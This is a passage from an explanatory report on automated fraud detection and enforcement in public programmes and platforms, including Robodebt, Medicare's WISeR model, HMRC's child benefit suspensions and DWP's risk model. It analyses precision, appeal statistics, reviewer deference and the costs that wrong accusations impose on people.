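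By January 2017 the department had issued 169,000 debt notices and recovered A$300 million. Those figures led to talk of applying the method to age and disability pensions for another A$1 billion. The 2018 budget extended the scheme into 2021 and counted on a further A$373 million. The totals included money from people who had paid debts they didn't owe, without separating it from genuine recoveries. A Senate committee saw a fundamental conflict of interest, because the department collected more when people found it harder to prove their income.

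In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and stopped raising them without other evidence. Six months later it announced it would scrap the scheme and repay 470,000 debts in full.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Recovered by September 2019 | 785 |
| Spent on the scheme | −606 |
| Apparent gain | 179 |
| First estimate of refunds | −721 |
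| Result after refunds | −542 |

The scheme seemed to be making money for more than three years, but on these figures it lost over half a billion dollars, before counting the settlements with claimants. The table also leaves out what happened to the people accused. The inquiry found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the inquiry's report was published.

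### Medicare's WISeR model

Robodebt was a government department's own project. A government can also hire a company to do the checking and pay it a share of the savings.

In January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began doing this in traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. CMS plans to run the programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, until the end of 2031. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company (the "vendor") in each state.

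WISeR started with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee surgery for arthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In April CMS postponed two others, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

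A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating a patient. The vendor is supposed to reply within three days, using AI and its own clinicians. A doctor who treats the patient without asking must send in medical records before Medicare pays, and Medicare's regional contractor denies the claim if no records arrive within 45 days. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed.

Medicare's regional contractors also review some claims, but CMS pays them for what the reviews cost, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. A WISeR vendor earns money only from requests and claims that it refuses. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for a refused request:

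fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient receives the service. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps the vendor from being paid for savings that CMS was already making. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a good score, 95 percent for a middle score and 90 percent for a poor score.

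If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10 percent, a vendor with a good score earns $450 for a refusal. With the worst possible score, it earns $405. (Hospitals had objected to a smaller share. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, quotes the American Hospital Association's warning that a fee of 10 to 20 percent of savings would create a "perverse incentive to deny care".)

The benchmark is an estimate of spending that never happened. It doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead, even though vendors must suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request. If Medicare refuses a $2,000 procedure and pays $1,200 for physiotherapy and painkillers, it saves $800, but the vendor's fee is still based on $2,000.

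### What guards against a wrong refusal

CMS knows that the fee could tempt vendors to refuse too many requests, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician about it. CMS audits the vendors' decisions and can withhold payment from a vendor that performs badly or remove it from the programme. A vendor gets at most one fee per patient for a given service and bears the cost of handling resubmissions. It loses the fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. The vendors are also introducing exemptions for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90 percent of them approved.

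Some of these protections are weaker than they sound. EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the programme, points out that a low quality score cuts a vendor's pay by only 5 to 10 percent. A vendor whose score fell from best to worst could make up the lost income with about 11 percent more paid refusals.

An approved resubmission cancels the fee only if the doctor sent it within 120 days. After that, the guide treats the request as a new one. As the rules are worded, if the vendor refuses a patient's request in January and approves it on resubmission in June, the January fee still stands.

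After a refusal, nobody can formally appeal until someone has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. A doctor who does this may never be paid. Resubmitting the request is much easier, and most corrections will probably come that way.

### What a doubtful refusal is worth

Suppose a vendor receives a request for the $2,000 service and there is an even chance that Medicare should cover it. Approving it earns nothing. Refusing it earns $450, and the vendor may have to give that back. If *w* is the probability that a refusal is wrong and *s* is the share of wrong refusals that doctors or patients get reversed in time, then

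expected fee = $450 × (1 − *w* × *s*).

| Vendor's decision | Expected fee |
|---|---|
| Approve | $0 |
| Refuse, and keep the fee whatever happens | $450 |
| Refuse, repay on reversal, one in five wrong refusals reversed | $405 |
| Refuse, repay on reversal, three in five reversed | $315 |
| Refuse, repay on reversal, all reversed | $225 |

Repaying the fee makes a doubtful refusal less profitable, but refusing still earns the vendor more than approving in every row, because a vendor that repays the fee ends up in the same position as if it had approved.

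The vendor's own costs could weaken its incentive to refuse, leaving that incentive strongest for expensive treatments. Suppose a refusal costs $60 more to handle than an approval, because of the clinician's review and any resubmission. With a $450 fee, refusing a request the vendor knows is valid is still profitable unless doctors get more than 87 percent of such refusals reversed (1 − 60/450). For a $200 service, the fee would be only $45, so the vendor would do better to approve.

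The appeal rate therefore matters a great deal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that patients and doctors rarely appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, although 67 percent of the refusals they did appeal were overturned. A patient whose refusal is reversed after six weeks has still spent those weeks in pain, and the vendor's fee doesn't reflect that unless the delay affects the vendor's quality score.

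This model covers only money. Vendors presumably also want CMS to keep them in the programme, and they employ clinicians who have professional duties.

Medicare already had contractors working on commission. Its recovery auditors look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has paid. They receive a share of the money they recover, and they return that fee if the provider gets the finding overturned on appeal. WISeR has the same kind of repayment rule, but the conditions for it are better in recovery auditing. The patient has already been treated, so a wrong finding takes money and time from the hospital but doesn't delay anyone's care. The fee is a share of money that Medicare actually gets back. Recovery auditors also earn a fee for finding underpayments, which gives them some reason to look for errors in the provider's favour. A WISeR vendor gets nothing for finding that a request it was about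 to refuse is valid.

### Refusals and delays so far

The number of refusals is unclear because two counts from the records released through EFF's lawsuit are hard to reconcile. EFF counted more than 20,000 requests refused by two vendors in the first three months, and found that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 refusals for two vendors.

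PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, by contrast, the vendor Cohere Health approves about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92 percent of requests in 2024, but WISeR covers services that CMS picked because it suspected waste, so a lower rate could be justified.

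Virtix and Cohere work under the same fee formula, so the fee can't explain the whole difference between them. They may receive different kinds of requests, or one may review them more carefully. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS shortly before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would temporarily approve every request automatically.

CMS doesn't seem to have published any appeal figures. Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked it in June for appeal rates in each state, along with the numbers of approvals and refusals. Without these figures, nobody outside the programme can estimate *s*.

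There is more evidence about delays. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, the vendor had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix, which handles Washington, about "denial patterns that raise questions". In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The vendors that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

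The Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), which sets out Democrats' case for ending the programme, claims that vendors often meet the deadline by refusing requests, which forces doctors to submit them again. A vendor that did this could appear to be on time while delaying the patient's care.

A count of refusals misses the harm to people who do get approval. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for an injection in his spine. On one trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, after ten hours on the road in total.

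WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of the programme. A House committee had already approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### The case for savings targets

Fraud and waste use up money that could pay for other people's benefits or treatment. When it set up WISeR, CMS cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that spending on skin substitutes, one of the services CMS chose, ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, partly because prices differed. An official who never has to report savings may have little reason to look into a gap like that.

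Savings also give governments a common measure. A finance ministry deciding whether to hire fraud investigators or nurses can compare what each investigator costs with how much public money they protect. A count of flags is much less useful for that decision. A published target lets voters check whether ministers delivered what they promised.

Requiring advance approval can save money without obvious harm. The Federal Register notice for WISeR (2025) cites an earlier programme that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips. The programme refused some patients, but CMS found no resulting increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is reasonable evidence for advance approval, at least for ambulance trips, but weaker evidence for paying reviewers by the refusal, because the requests were handled by Medicare's ordinary contractors, who were not paid that way.

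Deterrence is another argument for enforcement, but these schemes don't count the money it saves. If doctors stop requesting unnecessary procedures because they expect a refusal, Medicare saves money but the vendor earns nothing from it. If people stop making false claims, the agency has fewer payments to stop. A system could therefore report falling savings because it was working, and a manager with a fixed target would have to make up the shortfall elsewhere.

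The British government, for example, has committed since the autumn budget of 2024 to £14.6 billion of gross savings by 2030–31, according to the October answer published by UK Parliament. The government plans to meet this commitment with up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff, more reviews of Universal Credit and Pension Credit claims, new legal powers and continued prosecutions. The current rate of benefit fraud is 2.2 percent, according to the same answer, down from a peak of 3.0 percent in 2021–22.

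The British plan differs from Robodebt in important ways. It pays for more staff to examine claims, and DWP says staff will still make the decisions. Nothing in the answer suggests that DWP intends to raise debts from averages. A review could also find that a claimant has been getting too little.

But "gross" savings normally means savings before deducting the cost of achieving them, and the answer doesn't explain how DWP will treat payments that it stops and later restores. If the department counts a saving when it stops a payment and doesn't remove it after a successful appeal, Tom's £7,000 would help it reach the target. If it removes savings only after successful appeals, the total counted toward the target would still include money withheld from honest people who never appealed.

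## Human review, appeals and reversed decisions

Tom's £7,000 stays in the agency's savings total until somebody finds the mistake. A reviewer might find it before the agency stops his money, or Tom might prove it afterwards on appeal. Either would spare him some of the harm, but the system will treat the next person differently only if the agency uses the result to revise its labels, threshold or targets.

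### Families that had not emigrated

In the autumn of 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. By late July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 were still eligible and about 9,300 were not, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 39 percent of the flags were therefore correct.

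Child benefit goes to 6.9 million families, and a parent may have no contact with HMRC between first claiming for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. Someone who emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving it for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these people using travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

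The 2024 pilot began with 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office checked them against airline data and sent HMRC the 4,183 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Airlines send these data before departure, so they include people who then cancelled their trips. They also omit the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry. HMRC knew about such gaps, and its experienced staff first searched payroll records and dropped 527 matches who showed signs of still working in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived. It found 61 percent ineligible.

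HMRC's other child benefit checks had a precision of about 50 percent, so officials saw the pilot as a success and as support for suspending payments before asking questions. But 1,411 eligible people lost payments during the pilot.

At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced people who were supposed to do it weren't available in time, and HMRC thought it too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. The workshop also introduced a 14-page form with 73 questions for anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one by mistake, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC opened some cases about absences that had ended before the child was born.

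HMRC told the auditors that a member of staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. In the busiest week, staff opened 5,240 cases. Without the payroll check, they had little other evidence to weigh against the travel match, and so little reason to disagree with it.

When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in late October, it cleared 5,327 people within about three weeks. If staff had run that check at the start, they would have avoided those suspensions and raised precision from 39 percent to about 50, but they would still have suspended some 9,000 other eligible claimants. The match itself was weak, especially in Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of the country and return by land through the Republic. Of the 826 claimants flagged there, 744 were eligible, a precision of 10 percent.

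### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC's count depends on how much proof it asked for. After the public outcry, it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. It thinks this is why fewer claimants were found ineligible than in the pilot. Some of the 14,400 may have been abroad.

The 9,300 may also include mistakes, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply. Not replying is better evidence that a flag was correct here than it was in Michigan, because parents who have emigrated are unlikely to see a letter sent to a British address, and those who still live in Britain will probably notice that the money has stopped. But some residents may have missed the letter or given up on the form.

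Early results were misleading too. At the end of December 2025, only 8 percent of the closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but two months later the figure was 41 percent. Eligible parents had good reason to answer quickly, while the cases of people who never answered presumably closed only after the deadlines had passed.

Published totals differ partly for these reasons. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, gave a figure of more than 17,000, which later data have replaced. HMRC had corrected earlier figures by March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure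 of "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

### What HMRC measured

HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or roughly £6,300 for each claimant it judged ineligible. Unlike the Robodebt totals, this figure seems to exclude money withheld from eligible people, and HMRC paid them their arrears. HMRC counted the harm to them as neither a gain nor a cost. Managers tracked the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, but had no direct measure of what claimants went through. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long eligible people had waited, on average, for their payments to resume. At least 1,000 of them were still waiting at the New Year.

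Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1 percent of recipients. The percentage was right, since the 23,794 families flagged were about 0.3 percent of those who receive the benefit, but it did not indicate how many of them would be innocent. HMRC also argued that targeted checks were better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim from time to time. That is a serious argument if the check is a letter, but a much weaker one if the check begins by stopping the family's money.

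Complaints about child benefit did not rise, even as HMRC was suspending payments to more eligible people than ineligible ones. Claimants telephoned instead, and calls per open case rose from 4 percent in mid-September to 19 percent in early November. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of those whose payments it had wrongly suspended, so the compensation bill was a poor measure of the scheme's errors.

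HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with better travel data and the payroll check restored to the start of the process. It now gives people a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July, staff had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. If that share holds, around half of the flags are still wrong. HMRC has reduced the harm of a wrong flag more than the proportion of wrong flags, because an eligible parent who answers the first letter in time now keeps her payments throughout.

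Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government predicted in 2024, and says HMRC is working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal is to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards for people whose time abroad came before their claim. HMRC has learned from the first rollout, but the forecast still gives it a reason to widen the search again.

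### Universal Credit and the missing denominator

DWP has done more than HMRC to keep its reviewers independent of the software, because it withholds the model's score from them. But it is hard to establish how many flagged people turn out to be honest. DWP's fairness assessment says that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as a random sample but doesn't give the rate in either group. DWP also estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25, or at most 7.5 percent. If a request picked at random had a 7.5 percent chance of being fraudulent, a flagged one would have a chance of about 22 percent, and nearly four in five flagged people would be honest. If the random rate were 2 percent, about 94 percent of flagged people would be honest.

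These figures are rough. The range measures money rather than people, and it covers only fraud that got past DWP's controls. It is also very wide, and DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries that would narrow it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of correspondence with MPs.

The assessment is more informative about differences between groups. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 58% as often. An older person's request was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be flagged but not refused. DWP accepts that the model is not working as well as expected for some age groups.

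DWP treats it as a "good" outcome when a group's flagging and refusal rates differ from the comparison group's in the same direction. Couples pass this test because both of their rates are lower than those of single claimants. But the model flagged couples only 17 percent less often, while staff refused their flagged requests 76 percent less often, so a flag on a couple was much less likely to be right than a flag on a single claimant. The test doesn't reveal this because it doesn't account for the size of the differences.

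An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reports that DWP showed it evidence that the model doesn't use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. That may well be true even though the model flags foreigners more than twice as often, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality.

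Staff evidently used information beyond the referrals, because they refused flagged older people and couples much less often than other flagged people. If they had simply gone along with every referral, they would have refused flagged people at the same rate in every group. This doesn't show whether their refusals were correct. A person whom DWP wrongly refuses may just ask again, but unless someone goes back to the first decision, it remains in the data as a fraud that the model correctly flagged.

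In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims DWP's models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023 and what proportion staff had upheld. The answer published by UK Parliament gave neither number and instead stated that no model refers claims directly for investigation. Even if an advance check doesn't count as an investigation, the two numbers would show how many honest people it delays. The same numbers will be needed for the model that DWP was testing in November to help select Universal Credit claims for review. Researchers quoted by IBTimes UK have warned that this model could disadvantage some claimants. DWP's answer is that staff will make every decision, but staff also made every decision at HMRC.

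### What an appeal rate can hide

After imposing a penalty, the enforcer usually depends on the flagged person to report a mistake. Suppose a system flags 10,000 people, and 3,000 of the flags are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people appeals and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the enforcer reverses 240 decisions. It could then report an error rate of 2.4 percent, although the true rate is 30 percent.

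Some rightly flagged people appeal too. If 2 percent of the 7,000 do so and all of them lose, they add 140 appeals, so 240 of 440 appeals succeed, or 55 percent. Using correct figures from the same records, a critic could cite the 55 percent as evidence that most flags are wrong, and the enforcer could cite the 2.4 percent as evidence that hardly any are.

In symbols, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, *g* the share of rightly flagged people who appeal, and *s* the share of wrongly flagged appellants who win. If the guilty always lose,

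reversals per flag = *e* × *a* × *s*

success rate of appeals = *eas* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*g*).

An enforcer can observe the left-hand sides but not *e*, *a*, *g* or *s*. There are too many unknowns to solve for the error rate, so very different systems can produce identical appeal statistics.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
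| Wrongly flagged people who appeal | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Rightly flagged people who appeal | about 1.6% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Appeals | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| Successful appeals | 240 | 240 | 240 |

If the people who decide appeals are right to uphold those 240 appeals, at least 240 flags were wrong. The true number can be much higher. In Michigan, appeals had settled fewer than 5,000 fraud cases, but officials later reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed.

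The child benefit records have a similar gap. People whom HMRC finds ineligible can ask for a formal review, called a mandatory reconsideration. Between February and July 2026, the number of claimants recorded as ineligible fell by about 300, apparently mostly because of these reviews. That is a little over 1 percent of the 23,794 people flagged. HMRC had cleared some 14,000 others before they reached that stage, so the statistics on formal reviews don't include them.

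Using reversals to measure error also gives managers an incentive to discourage appeals. If the operators of system B halve the number of people who appeal by hiding the form or shortening the deadline, reversals fall from 2.4 to 1.2 percent of flags, even though the system flags the same people. Making appeals easier would raise the measured error rate, and a manager would have to explain the increase to a superior.

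### Platforms and their users

The largest public set of appeal figures comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act. By Pingen's count, platforms reversed about 30 percent of the decisions users contested, and so admitted to some 50 million mistakes. But the 30 percent is a success rate for appeals, like the 55 percent in the example, so we can infer little from it about the decisions nobody contested. A person whose joke disappears from a comment thread may not bother to appeal, while someone who has lost the account that brings in her customers will probably appeal even if she did break the rules.

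The Act requires platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely on automation alone to resolve them.

In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. The removals affected less than 1 percent of what people posted, and a similarly small figure made HMRC's scheme look harmless in advance.

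Kaplan announced that Meta would require much more confidence before its systems removed a post. The systems would keep looking for serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. A few months later, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent.

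Whatever Meta's political reasons for the change, it is a fairly clear case of a company estimating how many of its flags were wrong and then moving its threshold. Some of the harm now falls on users who see more abuse. By Meta's later precision figures, up to one in eight of its actions on Instagram are still wrong.

Those appeal figures don't separate deleted comments from closed accounts, which are a far heavier penalty. In July 2025, BBC News reported that Meta had wrongly accused Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored accounts after the BBC raised the cases with its press office. If someone loses an appeal but gets the account back because a journalist called, the ban still counts as correct in the appeal statistics unless Meta corrects them.

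### The nH Predict lawsuit

A US lawsuit shows how much people can read into a high success rate. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment even when the patients' doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

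According to the complaint, nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because about nine in ten appealed refusals are reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those appeals can't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

The 0.2 percent doesn't show that patients were content, either. People in a nursing home after a fall or a stroke are in a poor position to fight an insurer, and they must either leave or pay while they wait. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint says his family paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month for about a year to keep him in care.

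In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations about nH Predict were true.

A successful appeal did not necessarily change the targets set for staff. In 2023, an investigation by the health news site STAT found that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary responsible for the program, had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the program's estimate, later narrowed to 1 percent. If staff applied the 1 percent target to each patient, a stay estimated at 20 days could differ from the estimate by only about five hours. A case manager with such a target has a reason to follow the estimate even when she thinks the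 patient needs longer.

### When reviewers defer to the software

Governments and companies often defend automated enforcement by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much this protects people depends on what the reviewer knows and how long she has to think. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that compared diagnoses with approved tests and treatments. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so whatever the program's merits, the doctors' approval added almost nothing to its checks.

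Reviewers may also defer to automated suggestions when nobody is hurrying them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82 percent to 46 percent.

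A fraud investigator can telephone the claimant, so their position differs from that of a radiologist reading a scan. The closest evidence from public services is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong.

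These call workers had information that HMRC's temporary staff mostly lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score conflicted with what they already knew. They were also free to disagree with it. DWP's reviewers also have other information about the claimant, which fits the evidence that they reject the model's weaker referrals more often. Experience alone is not enough. Michigan's investigators were experienced, but they worked from the same logic trees as MiDAS, and the state later reversed 44 percent of the cases they had handled.

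Even good reviewers can't make up for very low precision. In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, the system flagged 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people. Suppose a caseworker reviews each flagged case before any payments stop. The table compares caseworkers who clear one in five of the honest claimants with caseworkers who clear four in five. Both groups also mistakenly clear one in ten of the fraudsters.

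| | No review | Reviewers catch 20% of wrong flags | Reviewers catch 80% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters penalised | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Honest people penalised | 4,950 | 3,960 | 990 |
| Precision after review | 15% | 17% | 45% |

The middle column shows roughly what to expect from reviewers who usually defer to the flag, and it is hardly better than no review. In the last column, the reviewers correct four out of five mistakes, but most of the people the agency penalises are still honest. If one in ten of those 990 people appeals and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the agency will record 79 mistakes.

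## Estimating what a wrong accusation costs a person

An agency that found all 990 of those honest people would know how many it had wronged, but not how much each had lost. The threshold formula needs that amount too, and the £2,000 in the earlier examples was a guess. Some of the harm is simple to calculate, and for the rest there are a few good studies, mostly of people in similar situations.

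### Money, debt and time

Tom went without £500 a month for four months and then received the £2,000 in arrears, so his loss is what the delay cost him, not the £2,000 itself. If he borrowed £500 at the start of each month on an overdraft at 40 percent a year, he paid about £167 in interest. If the calls, forms and hearing took him 20 hours, and his time is worth £12 an hour, that adds £240. The total is about £400.

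If he had not appealed, he would have lost the £1,000 the agency demanded back and all the later payments he was entitled to, a total of £7,000 if the claim would have run for another year. The same wrong flag therefore costs £400 or £7,000, depending on whether anyone corrects it. If one in ten wrongly flagged people appeals and 80 percent of those who appeal win, the average cost is close to £6,500. An agency that estimated the harm only from successful appeals would get about one-sixteenth of that figure.

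### Health

In England, the government reassessed about a million people on disability benefits between 2010 and 2013. *First, Do No Harm* (Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2015) compared trends across 149 local areas. For every 10,000 people reassessed, it found about 6 additional suicides (uncertainty range 2 to 9) and 2,700 additional people reporting mental health problems.

The study compared areas, not individuals, so it couldn't show whether the people who died had been reassessed. Reassessment is also not an accusation, and many people kept their benefit. But the result shows how a rare harm can make up most of the average cost. At £2 million per death, a round figure near the one British transport planners use, 6 deaths in 10,000 come to £1,200 per person reassessed, several times what Tom lost in interest and time.

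Evidence on how debt affects mental health is mixed. Ong, Theseira and Ng (2019) followed 196 low-income people in Singapore after a charity paid off up to S$5,000 of their long-standing debts. Each additional debt account cleared made anxiety 11 percent less likely. In two much larger randomised trials in the United States, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) cancelled medical debts with a face value of $169 million for 83,401 people and found no average improvement in mental health. Many of those debts were old, and few people were still paying them. A debt that a benefits agency takes out of someone's wages is harder to ignore, so the Singapore result is probably the better guide.

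### Lost work, lost accounts and a bad name

A month without work cost the delivery courier wrongly banned in New York about $1,565. A fraud finding can also make the next job harder to get. In *The Edge of Stigma*, Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues (2014) sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs in Minnesota. One of each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Employers called those applicants back about 4 percentage points less often. A fraud finding by a state agency may do more damage, because it bears on honesty and looks official.

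No trial seems to have measured what a wrongful account ban does to people. The closest is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users in the United States to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median user wanted about $100 to leave, yet those who left reported being slightly happier. Because they had agreed to leave, knew when they could return, and had not been accused of anything, the result is little evidence of how a ban would affect someone like a photographer who gets her bookings through her account.

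Declined payments have been studied even less. Most of the figures come from companies that sell fraud screening, which survey shoppers about whether they would return to the shop but not about what they had to go without.

### Children taken into care

The most serious harm attributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is that children were taken from their parents. Officials can count these children, but estimating how many would have stayed at home without the scandal is much harder.

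The local broadcaster Haarlem105 reported official figures that nearly 2,100 of about 68,000 children of affected parents had gone into care since 2015, and that 645 were still away from home. A later match of government records found that someone had requested the removal of 3,104 children of 1,878 affected parents, according to a letter to parliament from the minister for legal protection (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2024).

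In *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), Statistics Netherlands (CBS) tried to determine whether being wronged by the tax administration led to court-ordered child protection or merely coincided with it. Such orders include supervision at home as well as removal. The study covered just under 5,000 parents who were first wronged between 2012 and 2018. Over three years, about 4 percent of their families had an order, compared with 1 percent of other families who received the childcare allowance.

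The fourfold difference appears to reflect difficulties the affected families already had before the tax administration wronged them. More of them were single parents, and 44 percent were in the poorest fifth of Dutch households, compared with 11 percent of other recipients. When the researchers compared them with families who had similar incomes, households and histories, the rate was about 4 percent in both groups. They found no evidence that the scandal had led to more protection orders, either on average or among single parents, poor families or families with a migrant background.

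The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, led by Mariëtte Hamer, reached a very different conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). It interviewed families whose children had gone into care, and concluded that in nearly all of them the scandal had damaged family life so badly that it led to the children's removal. Debts brought stress, lost jobs and conflict between partners. Parents were ashamed that people saw them as frauds, and some children, who didn't know where the debts came from, thought they were to blame.

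Both findings could be right. The commission's interviews are good evidence of how a debt can end in a removal, but they can't show how much more often this happened, because the commission had no comparison group. The statisticians had one, but they didn't know how much each family owed, so their average mixes families who owed €1,500 with families who owed €50,000. They also couldn't study removals separately. If their comparison group was about as large as the affected one, they could have missed a real difference of roughly 0.8 percentage points by chance. Among the 43,753 parents the government had recognised as victims by the end of 2025, that would be about 340 families.

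Attributing all 2,100 placements to the scandal would almost certainly overestimate the harm. But assuming there was no harm would mean treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none, which the statisticians warn against.

### What governments paid afterwards

Another approach is to look at what wrongly accused people later received. The table leaves out refunds of money that the agencies should not have taken, except in the Dutch case, where the payments combine damages with the allowance that parents had wrongly lost.

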